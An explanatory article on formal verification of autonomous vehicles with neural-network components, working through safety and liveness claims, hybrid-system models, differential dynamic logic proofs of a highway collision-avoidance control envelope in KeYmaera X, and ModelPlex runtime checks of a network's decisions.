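# Formal guarantees for autonomous systems with learned components: assurance tools based on temporal logic, differential equations and state machines

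## What is claimed about an autonomous system, and the formal languages for saying it

Formal verification of autonomous systems uses mathematical logic to establish how a self-driving car, an aircraft or a robot can and cannot behave. An engineer writes a model of the system and a claim about it, both in a language with an exact meaning, and derives the claim from the model, usually with software that carries out or checks the derivation. Autonomous vehicles are hard to verify this way because they increasingly contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training instead of written rules and can't be predicted by reading the code. There is still fairly little research on verifying systems with such components. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) covers 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that applied formal methods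 to autonomous robots, and only 31 of them dealt with a learned component.

### A car that must stop

As an example, suppose a car is on a straight lane with an obstacle ahead at position S. The car has position p and speed v, and it can accelerate at up to A and brake at a rate B. Most of the formulas below come from *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015), a tutorial built around nearly the same example, with a stop sign as the obstacle.

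If the car drives by camera, it has four main parts, which *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) arranges in a loop. The sensor captures an image of the road. A neural network, the learned component, uses the image to estimate the state, meaning the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed. The controller turns the estimate into a command to accelerate or brake. The command changes the car's physical motion, the fourth part, which changes the camera's view, and the cycle repeats with the next image. The four parts together are called the closed loop.

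The controller acts on the network's estimate of p, not on p itself. An error of three metres is harmless when the obstacle is two hundred metres away but may not be when it is thirty metres away, and the effect also depends heavily on whether errors in successive images cancel or accumulate. A test score for the network alone therefore establishes little about how the car will behave. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about systems built on large general-purpose models, where strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the system around it behaves correctly. It is also hard to specify what the network should do, because no one has a definition of an obstacle in terms of pixels. Mitra and colleagues explain that one can instead specify a limit on the difference between the estimate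 and the true state.

### What driving can and cannot settle

Test-driving the car finds faults, but it will probably miss one that occurs once in a hundred million miles. Azaiez and colleagues quote Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that testing shows "the presence, not the absence of bugs".

In the RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculate how many miles autonomous cars must drive to demonstrate their reliability. Let R be the probability that a car gets through one mile without a failure. The probability that it gets through n miles is then Rⁿ, and n failure-free miles support the claim that the reliability is at least R with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that an autonomous car is no worse requires n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), or 275 million miles without a death. A hundred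 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require some 8.8 billion miles.

At the time, Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, has now covered 271 million without a driver, and the company calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). An independent study over about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Driving data are therefore enough to compare autonomous cars with human drivers on events as common as crashes.

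For deaths, however, the formula would give a confidence just short of 95% even if all 271 million miles had passed without one. The formula also treats every mile as a trial of the same car under the same conditions, and miles driven with older software in other cities fit that assumption badly. Moreover, a commercial service had to drive those miles on public roads, so they can't help someone who must decide beforehand whether to allow the car there.

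### Safety claims and mission-success claims

A safety claim is that something bad never happens. For the car, this could be that it never hits the obstacle, meaning p ≤ S at every moment. A mission-success claim is that the system achieves its task, such as the car reaching the stop line or its destination. A parked car satisfies the safety claim but fails the mission-success claim.

Computer scientists call this the distinction between safety and liveness. Lamport's *Session 9 Liveness* gives a programming example similar to the parked car. At most one process at a time may run a stretch of code called a critical section, and an algorithm in which no process ever enters the section trivially meets that requirement.

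Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined safety and liveness in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a program's execution as an infinite sequence of states. A safety property, such as never colliding, is one that every violating execution breaks at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy it. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of an execution can be continued into one that satisfies it. Eventually reaching a destination is an example, since a car that has not arrived may still arrive. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

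Safety and liveness also need different proofs. A safety proof shows that some condition always holds. A liveness proof shows that some quantity that cannot decrease forever, such as the number of whole metres left to drive, keeps decreasing.

"The car eventually arrives" is a weak promise, because it sets no limit on how long the car may take. Lamport's reply to this complaint is that adding a deadline turns the claim into a safety property, because an observer need only watch until the deadline has passed. "The car arrives within ten minutes" is therefore a safety property in the logician's sense, but it is still about the task, so it counts as a mission-success claim with or without the deadline. Real projects usually need both mission-success claims and claims about avoiding harm. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe an underwater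 vehicle that must follow a pipe or cable while avoiding obstacles. The vehicle could avoid every obstacle by staying on the surface, but then it would not carry out its mission.

### Four languages

**First-order logic over the real numbers** consists of arithmetic on real-valued variables, comparisons such as ≤, the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). The condition that the car can still stop in time is a formula of this language:

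p + v²/(2B) ≤ S

The term v²/(2B) is the stopping distance. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the distance is 40 metres. An algorithm can decide whether any such formula is true as long as the arithmetic uses only addition and multiplication, a result that goes back to Alfred Tarski. In the worst case, the computing time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so engineers try hard to keep that number down.

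The inequality is true or false at a single moment. **Linear temporal logic** (LTL) is a logic for whole sequences of states, where a state assigns a value to each variable. It has four basic operators.

| Operator | True of a sequence when | For the car |
|---|---|---|
| always φ (□φ) | φ holds in this state and every later one | always p ≤ S |
| eventually φ (◇φ) | φ holds in this state or some later one | eventually v = 0 |
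| next φ (○φ) | φ holds in the following state | always (too close implies next brake) |
| φ until ψ (φ U ψ) | ψ holds at some point, and φ holds in every state before it | brake until v = 0 |

"Always" and "eventually" can be combined. "Always eventually φ" means that φ holds infinitely often, which suits a patrol robot that must keep returning to a checkpoint. "Until" is one of Alpern and Schneider's examples of a property that combines safety and liveness. In "brake until v = 0", the safety part is that the car does not release the brake before it stops, and the liveness part is that it does stop. LTL counts steps, not seconds. Lamport warns against assuming that a step from one state to the next represents the passing of time, so "next" means "one control cycle later" only if the modeller has built the model that way.

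Neither language describes how the car moves. **Differential equations** do:

p′ = v, v′ = a

The prime marks a rate of change, so position changes at the rate v and speed changes at the rate a, the acceleration. Under full braking a = −B, so a car that starts braking at speed v has speed v − Bt after t seconds and stops at t = v/B. In that time it covers v·(v/B) − (B/2)·(v/B)² = v²/(2B), which is the stopping distance. The equations also need the restriction v ≥ 0, because without it the car in the model would brake to a standstill and then roll backwards.

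They also leave out friction, drag and the weight of the car. Quesel and colleagues mention a fuller braking model with five more variables but don't use it. Instead, they let the braking rate take any value between a weakest rate b and a strongest rate B, and compute the stopping distance from b. This makes the model less precise but the proof easier, and the proof still covers any car whose braking rate stays within that range.

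A **state machine** is a set of modes with rules for moving between them. The car needs three: drive, brake and stopped. It switches from drive to brake when the remaining distance falls to the stopping distance, from brake to stopped when v = 0, and from stopped to drive when the obstacle has gone. With finitely many modes, a program can search through every path. This exhaustive search is called model checking, and it is the most common method in the field, appearing in 130 of the 181 papers that Azaiez and colleagues collected. State machines and related models describe the system in 117 of the papers, and temporal logic describes the required property in 90. Differential equations describe the system in only 12.

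### Hybrid systems

A state machine with a differential equation in each mode is a hybrid system. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) uses a standard form, the hybrid automaton. Its state has a discrete part, the current mode, and a continuous part, the values of the real variables. A run consists of flows, during which the mode stays fixed and the variables follow its equation, and jumps, at which the mode or the variables change instantly. For the car, v′ = A in drive, v′ = −B in brake, and nothing changes in stopped.

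The jump from drive to brake now needs care. If the controller could react at the very instant when p + v²/(2B) reached S, the plain inequality would do. Real controllers read their sensors at intervals, at most ε seconds apart, and the car may be accelerating throughout the interval. Quesel and colleagues derive the condition under which it is safe to go on accelerating until the next reading:

p + v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)·(Aε²/2 + εv) ≤ S

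With A at 2 metres per second squared and half a second between readings, the 40-metre distance in the earlier example becomes 54.35 metres. The extra distance grows with the speed, which is why the tutorial warns against adding a fixed margin.

Modelers deliberately leave some choices open in hybrid models. In one version of the tutorial's car, the controller may pick any acceleration between −B and A while the condition holds, and may brake at any time. A proof about this model covers every controller that stays within those limits.

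When a system's model leaves choices open, one must specify whether a claim concerns all runs or some run. Differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for proving properties of hybrid systems, has a separate operator for each (Platzer, 2025, *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*). A safety claim must hold for all runs. "Some run reaches the goal" is a fairly weak form of mission success because it means only that arrival is possible. A car that could drive to its goal but never does would satisfy it.

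### Invariants, soundness and the limits of automation

A run can go on forever, so no one can check it moment by moment. A proof can instead use an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. If the invariant implies the claim, the claim holds for all time, by the same reasoning as mathematical induction.

The condition p + v²/(2B) ≤ S works, but the obvious candidate, p ≤ S, is too weak. A car one metre short of the obstacle at 20 metres per second satisfies p ≤ S but violates it a tenth of a second later, whatever the brakes do. While the car brakes, the left-hand side of the stronger condition changes at the rate v + (v/B)·(−B) = 0, because each metre travelled shortens the stopping distance by a metre. While the car accelerates, the left-hand side rises at the rate v·(1 + A/B), and the total rise over ε seconds is exactly the extra term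 in the condition for accelerating. A car that meets the stronger condition at one reading can therefore still stop at the next.

A claim can be provable only because the model leaves out the behavior that would violate it. Quesel and colleagues give the example of a cruise control that must never exceed a set speed. Their first model lets the car move only while its speed is at or below the limit, a condition meant to prompt the controller to act. In this model, the claim can be proved even for a controller that accelerates all the time. Once they add motion above the limit, the claim fails for that controller and still holds for the good one.

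Failed proofs can also be useful. When the braking condition was removed from the model of the stop-sign car, the proof tool KeYmaera generated a counterexample in which a car 23 units before the sign, at a speed of 986, is 75.79 units past it a tenth of a time unit later. These values are unrealistic for a car, but they reveal the missing condition.

A verification tool is sound if everything it proves is true of the model. A sound tool may still fail to prove some true statements, but that is less serious than proving a false one, which would make all its proofs unreliable. KeYmaera X, the successor of KeYmaera and the current prover for dL, keeps the code on which soundness depends to a few thousand lines, and Platzer reports that researchers have verified its proof rules in two other theorem provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq. Users must still trust the code that implements the rules and the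 programs it calls for arithmetic. Derivations in dL have also exposed several mistakes in earlier published principles for proving liveness of differential equations. Because soundness concerns only the model, a car can hit the obstacle despite a correct proof if its real brakes deliver less than B on a wet road. The difference between the formal model and the simulator or physical world it describes is called the model gap.

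No program can take any hybrid system and any safety claim and decide whether the claim holds. Henzinger and colleagues proved this with two-counter machines, simple programs that can only add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or test whether it is zero, yet can compute whatever any computer can. A hybrid system can store the two counters as values of continuous variables and imitate the program step by step, entering a "bad" state exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that decided whether the bad state is reachable would therefore also decide whether the program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Ordinary clocks and one stopwatch, a clock that can pause, are enough to build such a hybrid system. Mitra points out in *Reachability analysis* that automatic verification of invariants and safety properties is therefore impossible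 for this class of models.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every system, but individual systems can still have proofs, as the braking car does. Some classes of systems are also decidable, including those whose only continuous variables are clocks. Outside such classes, every tool is limited in some way. It may accept only certain kinds of equations, stop at a time limit, run with no guarantee of finishing, or need a person to supply the invariant when its own search fails.

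### Four kinds of result

A proof for unlimited time covers every run of the model, however long. The invariant argument for the car is one such proof, and it holds for all positive values of A, B and ε. Finding the invariant usually takes human work.

A proof for bounded time covers every run from a given set of starting states up to a horizon, say ten seconds. The tool computes the reachable set, which is all the positions and speeds the car can reach within that time, and checks that none lies beyond S. In practice it computes a somewhat larger set with a simpler shape. If the tool is sound, this set contains every state the car can reach, so the tool never misses a real violation within the horizon, though it may raise a false alarm when only the larger set touches the obstacle. Ten seconds may be enough for a braking manoeuvre that ends with the car at rest. For a car that drives all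 day, the proof doesn't cover anything after ten seconds unless the car is by then back in one of the starting states.

A probability bound with a stated confidence comes from samples. Suppose the car completes 2,995 independent simulated approaches without a collision. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock use, one may claim with 95% confidence that the probability of a collision in one approach is below one in a thousand. These two numbers are easy to confuse. One in a thousand is the bound on the car's collision probability, and 95% describes the test, which a car with a higher collision probability would pass less than 5% of the time.

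Researchers can also combine sampling with model checking. Mitra and colleagues describe work that measures how often a network mistakes one state for another, uses those frequencies as probabilities in a state machine, and computes the chance of ever reaching an error state, with confidence intervals because the frequencies are estimates. With or without model checking, the bound holds only for conditions like those sampled, so tests on dry roads in daylight give no bound for rain at night.

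The remaining kind of result is a check during operation. A monitor is a program that tests whether a formal condition still holds while the system runs. In the car, it could evaluate the condition for accelerating at every reading and hand control to a simple braking routine when the condition fails. Zheng and colleagues propose such an arrangement, with a learned controller, a monitor and a verified fallback. A monitor alone establishes something only about the run in progress, but together with a proof that the car can always stop from the point of handover, it supports a claim about all runs. Mitra and colleagues note that for cars that steer by camera, the true state is not available at run time. The monitor has to use estimates, and if its only source is a network that places the obstacle five metres too far away, it will let the car keep accelerating when it should brake.

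### Assurance cases

None of these results covers the whole car, and engineers combine them in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its claims. For the braking car the top claim might be that it does not hit obstacles on the roads it is meant for. Several narrower claims would support it:

- The control rule prevents collisions in the model, for which the evidence is a proof.
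- The brakes deliver at least B on those roads, for which the evidence is track tests.
- The controller reacts within ε seconds, for which the evidence is timing measurements.
- The network's distance estimate is wrong by no more than the rule allows for, for which the evidence is a statistical bound from test images.

The argument fails if any of these is false or if the list is incomplete. A case that covers only harm is a safety case, but the top claim can also concern the mission. The underwater vehicle in Farrell and colleagues' report had to follow the pipe and avoid obstacles. Its team broke down this objective partly in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links goals to the arguments and evidence for them. Another project in the same report applied several formal tools to a robot arm for grasping space debris, and ran the arm in simulation and on a physical testbed.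 The physical runs revealed gaps between requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation and what the hardware could do.

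## A highway car: proving that the control rule avoids collision

On a highway, the obstacle ahead is usually another moving car, which may brake at any moment. ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods, set this situation as a challenge: a neural network drives one car, the "ego car", in a highway simulator and must not collide with the cars around it. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) began without the neural network. They wrote a rule that limits which accelerations the ego car may choose, and proved in differential dynamic logic (dL) that a car obeying the rule never collides with another car in its lane.

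### Hybrid programs

A model in dL is a hybrid program, written in a language of seven constructs that combines differential equations with ordinary instructions. Hybrid automata can describe the same systems, but in *KeYmaera X*, Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues prefer programs because a proof about a program can build on separate proofs about its parts.

| Construct | Name | Effect |
|---|---|---|
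| ?ψ | test | continue if ψ is true, otherwise abandon the run |
| x := θ | assignment | give x the value of the expression θ |
| x := ∗ | arbitrary choice | give x any real value |
| x′ = θ & ψ | differential equation with a domain | let x follow the equation for any length of time during which ψ stays true |
| α ∪ β | choice | run either α or β |
| α ; β | sequence | run α, then β |
| α∗ | repetition | run α any number of times, including zero |

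Other instructions are combinations of these. An arbitrary choice followed by a test picks a value from a range, so a := ∗ ; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A) sets a to any acceleration between full braking and full throttle. "If ψ then α, else β" is (?ψ ; α) ∪ (?¬ψ ; β), because only one of the two tests can succeed.

The formula [α]φ is true in a state if φ holds after every run of α from that state. A safety theorem usually has the form "start → [α]φ", which means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies the starting condition, φ holds after every run of α. This guarantees that φ also holds throughout the motion. A differential equation can stop at any time and a repetition can stop after any number of rounds, so every moment of the motion is the end of some run, as Platzer points out.

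Safety claims do not cover abandoned runs, so a model in which every run fails a test and is abandoned would satisfy any safety claim. The modeller therefore has to make sure that the controller always has at least one action that passes.

### A toy car, proved in full

Prebet and colleagues introduce the method with a much simpler car. Its position p must stay positive. The controller sets the velocity v directly and chooses a new value at least once every T seconds.

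control: v := ∗ ; ?(p + Tv > 0)

motion: t := 0 ; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}

The controller may pick any velocity that would still leave the car at a positive position after T seconds. With p = 10 metres and T = 2 seconds, that means any velocity above −5 metres per second. In the motion part, t is a clock, and the domain t ≤ T ends the motion after at most T seconds. The claim is

T > 0 and p > 0 → [(control ; motion)∗] p > 0

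The proof is by induction over the rounds of the repetition, with the claim p > 0 itself as the invariant. The theorem assumes that p > 0 holds at the start, so only the induction step remains to be proved: a round that starts with p > 0 also ends with p > 0.

KeYmaera X proves the induction step by rewriting it with axioms, each of which removes one program construct. The axiom for sequences turns [α ; β]φ into [α][β]φ, so the control part and the motion part come apart. An arbitrary choice of v becomes "for all v", and a test becomes the "if" part of an implication. The differential equation gives way to its solution, since a car that starts at p with constant velocity v is at p + sv after s seconds. What remains is

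for all v: if p + Tv > 0, then p + sv > 0 for all s from 0 to T

This formula contains no program, only arithmetic on real numbers, and an algorithm can decide it. It is also easy to check by hand:

p + sv = (1 − s/T)·p + (s/T)·(p + Tv)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of p and p + Tv. Both are positive, so the average is positive, which completes the proof. The controller can also always choose a v that passes the test, because v = 0 passes whenever p > 0.

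### Control envelopes

The control part of the toy model is a control envelope, a rule stating which actions are allowed in each state. The proof covers any controller that obeys this rule, such as one that creeps towards zero or one that always stands still.

An envelope should allow as much as it safely can, so that the controller can pursue other aims. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of train software that keeps to the speed limit and can choose among the remaining actions to save fuel. The toy envelope is as permissive as possible, because any velocity it forbids would take the car to zero or beyond if the next decision came only after the full T seconds.

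Kabra and colleagues also compute envelopes automatically. They treat control as a game against the environment, which the controller must win whatever the environment does, and prove that a most permissive envelope always exists. Their practical algorithm searches only for envelopes in which a program can quickly check whether an action is allowed, so it may return a stricter one. For the highway, Prebet and colleagues derived the envelope from stopping distances.

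### Two cars on one lane

The highway model has two cars on a straight lane. The ego car has position xₑ, speed vₑ and acceleration aₑ, and the other car has xₒ, vₒ and aₒ. Each car is a single point in the model, so the two avoid a collision as long as the points stay at least one car length L apart. Neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed V. The program is

(other ; (ego ∪ ?(t < tₑ + T)) ; correction ; motion)∗

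The part "other" sets aₒ to any value from −B, the hardest braking possible, to the maximum acceleration A. The model does not require the other car to drive safely, so the proof has to cover everything it might do.

The part "ego" also picks any acceleration in this range and records the time of the decision as tₑ. If the choice fails a safety check, a fallback overrides it. When the ego car is behind, the fallback brakes at a rate of at least b. The ego car can always brake at rate b, but its actual braking may be anywhere between b and B and vary during the trip.

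In each round, the program can either run the ego controller or, if fewer than T seconds have passed since the controller's last decision, skip it using the test ?(t < tₑ + T). The other car can therefore change its acceleration many times before the ego car reacts, and the ego car's decisions need not come at regular intervals.

Both cars follow the equations x′ = v and v′ = a, within a domain that requires t ≤ tₑ + T and speeds between 0 and V. A domain can make a theorem trivially true, as happened with the cruise control that could not move above its speed limit. If a car in this model reached speed zero with its brakes still on, any further motion would leave the domain, so no more time could pass. The "correction" part prevents this by setting the acceleration to zero when a car has stopped or reached V.

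### The safe distance, case by case

Suppose the ego car is behind. The worst the other car can do is brake at B, which brings it to rest at xₒ + vₒ²/(2B). If the ego car brakes at b, it stops at xₑ + vₑ²/(2b). The stopping points must be more than a car length apart:

xₑ + vₑ²/(2b) + L < xₒ + vₒ²/(2B)

The cars must also be at least L apart now, because this inequality can hold even when a slower car already overlaps a faster one. A further condition depends on the acceleration the ego car chooses.

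If the car brakes at b or harder, the inequality above is enough. The stopping distance uses b even when the car is braking harder, because the brakes may deliver only b a moment later.

If it accelerates, keeps its speed or brakes more gently than b, it may have to continue like this for T seconds before it can react. In that time it travels d = vₑT + aₑT²/2 and reaches the speed vₑ + aₑT. From there it needs (vₑ + aₑT)²/(2b) to stop. Multiplying out the square gives

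(vₑ + aₑT)²/(2b) = vₑ²/(2b) + (aₑ/b)·(vₑT + aₑT²/2)

The last bracket is d again. From its current position, the car therefore needs vₑ²/(2b) + (1 + aₑ/b)·d in total, and the correction to the stopping distance is

(1 + aₑ/b)·(vₑT + aₑT²/2)

This is the extra term from the stop-sign car, now for any acceleration instead of only the maximum. The left-hand side of the inequality grows by this amount.

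The correction is wrong for a car that brakes gently but is slow enough to stop within the T seconds. With b = 5 and T = 1, a car travelling at 2 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared stops after 0.67 metres. The formula gives only 0.6 metres, because its calculation has the car rolling backwards for the rest of the second. In this case Prebet and colleagues use the car's actual stopping distance, vₑ² divided by twice its chosen braking rate.

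The case in which the ego car is ahead and the other car approaches from behind is nearly a mirror image. An observer moving at the top speed V sees both cars drift backwards, and sees a car "stop" when it reaches V. The ego car's fallback is to accelerate, and the worst case is a follower that accelerates as hard as it can. Suppose the ego car travels at 20 metres per second, the follower at 30, V is 40, and both cars accelerate at 5 metres per second squared. The ego car falls 40 metres behind the observer before it reaches V, and the follower falls 10 metres behind. The cars must therefore start more than 40 − 10 + L metres apart, or 35 metres if L is 5.

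### A worked example

Suppose the ego car drives at 30 metres per second behind a car driving at 20. All braking and acceleration is at 5 metres per second squared, T is 1 second and L is 5 metres.

- **To brake**, the ego car needs 30²/(2·5) = 90 metres to stop, and the car ahead needs 20²/(2·5) = 40. The gap must exceed 90 − 40 + 5 = 55 metres.
- **To keep its speed**, it covers another 30 metres before it can react, and its speed is unchanged when it starts to brake. The gap must exceed 55 + 30 = 85 metres.
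- **To accelerate**, it covers 30 + 2.5 = 32.5 metres in the first second and reaches 35 metres per second, from which it needs 35²/10 = 122.5 metres to stop. The gap must exceed 32.5 + 122.5 − 40 + 5 = 120 metres. The correction term gives the same result, since (1 + 5/5)·32.5 = 65 and 55 + 65 = 120.

At a gap of 100 metres, the control rule allows the ego car to keep its speed but not to accelerate at the full rate. At 70 metres the rule does not allow it to keep its speed, and at 50 metres even immediate braking might not prevent a crash.

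Uncertainty about the brakes increases the gap needed for braking. If the ego car can count on only 4 metres per second squared while the car ahead might brake at 6, their stopping distances become 112.5 and 33.3 metres, and the gap needed rises from 55 to about 84 metres.

The figure of 120 metres agrees with the minimum distance between cars in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), an established mathematical model of safe driving by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. With the numbers above, the RSS formula gives 115 metres between bumpers, or 120 between the reference points. The ABZ case study suggests using RSS, and Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues based their entry, *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, on the formula. It assumes that the rear car accelerates fully until it reacts, and their enforcement rule makes the car brake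 whenever the gap is smaller than the RSS distance. At 100 metres the car would have to brake, although holding its speed is safe. Prebet and colleagues' rule is more permissive because its distance depends on the action chosen.

Their rule is still stricter than necessary near the top speed. If the top speed V were 30 metres per second, pressing the accelerator at 30 would have no effect, yet the rule would still require 120 metres.

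### Why the rule works at every moment

When the ego car is behind, the theorem is that if the cars start at least L apart, with enough distance for the fallback to work, they remain at least L apart after every run of the program. The theorem has to exclude starting states from which no controller could avoid a crash.

An invariant for this program has to hold between decisions too, while the ego car may be accelerating and unable to react. Prebet and colleagues obtained one from the safety check by replacing T with the time left until the next decision is due, r = T + tₑ − t. For a car that will not stop before then, the invariant is

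xₑ + vₑ²/(2b) + (1 + aₑ/b)·(vₑr + aₑr²/2) + L < xₒ + vₒ²/(2B)

Apart from L, the left-hand side is the point where the ego car will stop if it holds its acceleration until the decision is due and then brakes at b. This point doesn't move while the car holds that acceleration, because the first two terms grow at the rate vₑ(1 + aₑ/b) and the third shrinks at the same rate as r decreases. The right-hand side changes at the rate vₒ(1 + aₒ/B), which is never negative because the other car can't brake harder than B. So if the inequality holds at the start of the motion, it holds until the end.

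This argument uses only rates of change, without solving the differential equations. The condition it establishes is a differential invariant. Under the simplest axiom of this kind, which Platzer describes, a quantity that starts at zero and has a rate of change of zero stays zero. The two cars' equations have simple solutions, so one could also substitute those, as in the toy proof. Most differential equations have no solution that can be written as a formula, so differential invariants are the more general method. For equations and conditions built from polynomials, dL's axioms suffice to prove every true invariant and disprove every false one.

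The order of the stopping points does not by itself rule out a collision before the cars stop. Suppose the cars are just touching, with xₑ + L = xₒ. The invariant then implies vₑ²/(2b) < vₒ²/(2B), and because b is at most B, the car in front must be faster. The distance xₒ − xₑ is therefore increasing at that moment, so it cannot fall below L.

The program's discrete steps also preserve the invariant. When the ego controller runs, r returns to T, and the invariant becomes the check that the new acceleration must pass. If the acceleration fails the check, the fallback brakes, which is safe because the invariant held before the step and so left room for braking. The ego car therefore always has an action that the envelope allows.

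### What KeYmaera X does with the proof

KeYmaera X carries out the same argument formally. The user supplies the invariant and a script of proof steps, called a tactic, and the prover applies axioms until only formulas of real arithmetic are left. It sends these to an external program that decides them by eliminating the quantifiers.

Tactics can be long and may contain mistakes, but a mistaken tactic can only fail, because only the prover's small kernel can certify a proof step. Fulton and colleagues built the first version of the kernel on 49 axioms. The results from the external arithmetic program are stored with the proof, so a sceptical user can check them with a second program.

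Prebet and colleagues report the following figures for the highway proofs.

| Proof | Total time | Of which arithmetic | Kernel steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego behind: motion preserves the invariant | 21.4 s | 10.6 s | 15,378 |
| Ego behind: no collision | 14.7 s | 8.2 s | 21,068 |
| Ego ahead: motion preserves the invariant | 14.5 s | 9.9 s | 17,456 |
| Ego ahead: no collision | 16.4 s | 6.9 s | 25,689 |

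Running the finished tactics for all four proofs takes 67 seconds, more than half of which goes to arithmetic. This does not include the work people did to find the invariant and write the tactics. LS-Lab (2025) published the complete proofs, so others can rerun them.

The result holds for a trip of any length because the invariant is true at the start and end of every round. The constants also remain symbols throughout the proof, so it does not need to be redone for a different car length, top speed, reaction time or pair of braking limits, provided the new values satisfy the basic conditions, such as b ≤ B.

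### What the theorem assumes

**The model has one lane and one other car.** In the worked example, if a car at 20 metres per second merges 40 metres in front of the ego car, the theorem no longer applies because the gap is below 55 metres. A third car can also create a conflict. If one car is close ahead and another is close behind, the fallback for the first is to brake and for the second is to accelerate, and the ego car can't do both.

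**The other car stays within its limits.** In particular, it never slows down faster than B. If it hits a broken-down lorry and stops dead, it doesn't travel the 40 metres it would have needed to brake, so the ego car would have needed a gap of 95 metres instead of 55.

**The proof assumes that the ego car has exact data on all positions and speeds.** If a sensor reads 29 metres per second when the true speed is 30, the computed stopping distance is 5.9 metres too short. The sensors must also have enough range. Bombarda and colleagues note that the simulator reports cars only up to 200 metres ahead, which can be less than the safe distance. With the braking rate and reaction time of the worked example, a car travelling at 40 metres per second could miss a stationary car 201 metres ahead and be only 161 metres away at its next decision, when it needs 165. A dL proof can account for small errors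 if they have a known bound. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, 2025) models them as moves by an opponent and proves safety for every error within the bound.

**The ego car reacts within T seconds and can always brake at b.** If a decision takes 1.5 seconds instead of 1, a car moving at a constant 30 metres per second travels 15 metres further than the rule allowed for.

The straight road makes the proof easier, because a car that steers has equations with sines and cosines, which are hard for KeYmaera X. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) avoids them in its model of the steering and speed controller of Autoware, an open-source driving system. It adapts an earlier robot model that gives the position of the next point on the route relative to the car. If that point is x metres ahead and y metres to the left, and the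 car drives at speed v along an arc of curvature k, the equations are x′ = v(ky − 1) and y′ = −vkx, which are polynomial.

Ishii also proved that the modelled car can reach the point, whereas Prebet and colleagues' theorem covers only safety. In Ishii's simulated drives, Autoware reached its target to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed.

The highway theorem also applies only to controllers that obey the envelope, and a neural network trained in a simulator may not obey it. A technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that a program can check against each of the network's decisions.

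## The same car driven by a neural network

The neural network in the highway challenge reads the positions and speeds of the ego car and up to four other cars. It computes a score for braking, keeping the current speed and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest score. Proving anything about the network inside KeYmaera X would require reasoning through all of its trained weights, and the prover is poorly suited to that. Prebet and colleagues therefore left their theorem as it was and checked the network's decisions against the envelope.

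### ModelPlex

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, reduced this kind of check to a formula of real arithmetic. It relates the values of the variables before a decision to their values afterwards, which carry a plus sign. For the toy car, whose position p must stay positive, the formula is

p⁺ = p and p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0

The decision must leave the position unchanged, set a velocity that keeps the car at a positive position for the next T seconds, and restart the clock. With p = 10 and T = 2, a new velocity of −4 passes because the car ends at 10 − 8 = 2, while −6 fails because it ends at 10 − 12 = −2.

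ModelPlex derives the formula from the control program. It starts from the statement that at least one run of the program leads from the old values to the new ones, which dL writes with angle brackets:

⟨v := ∗ ; ?(p + Tv > 0) ; t := 0⟩ (p = p⁺ and v = v⁺ and t = t⁺)

The axioms of dL then remove the program one construct at a time. The arbitrary choice becomes "there is a v", the test becomes a condition on that v, and the assignment puts 0 in place of t. This leaves "there is a v with p + Tv > 0, p = p⁺, v = v⁺ and 0 = t⁺". Since v must equal v⁺, the quantifier can be removed, which gives the formula above. Each step is a proof step in KeYmaera X, so the formula comes with a proof that the control program could have made any decision that satisfies it.

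A car's computer can evaluate such a formula with a few additions and multiplications. The formula covers a single decision, whereas monitors built from temporal logic can track a condition over a whole run.

The safety theorem also assumes that the car moves as the differential equations describe. ModelPlex produces a second formula to check this from successive sensor readings. For example, if a robot's top speed is 1 metre per second but its sensors put it 2 metres closer to a wall after one second, either the robot or the sensor does not fit the model. A fallback action can then start, but Mitsch and Platzer can only guarantee that it works if there is a limit on how far the real motion departs from the model.

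### The formula for the highway

The highway envelope restricts the car's acceleration, but the network outputs three numbers. Prebet and colleagues wrote a second control program that translates the highest number into an acceleration and then applies the envelope's checks. KeYmaera X proved that, apart from the three extra variables, every run of the new program is also a run of the old one, so the safety theorem also holds for the new program.

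They also simplified the ModelPlex formula, because it contained clocks and current accelerations that the network does not receive. Proving the simplified version equivalent to the original took 105 seconds, longer than the four collision proofs together. This proof assumes that the software around the network turns "brake" into actual braking.

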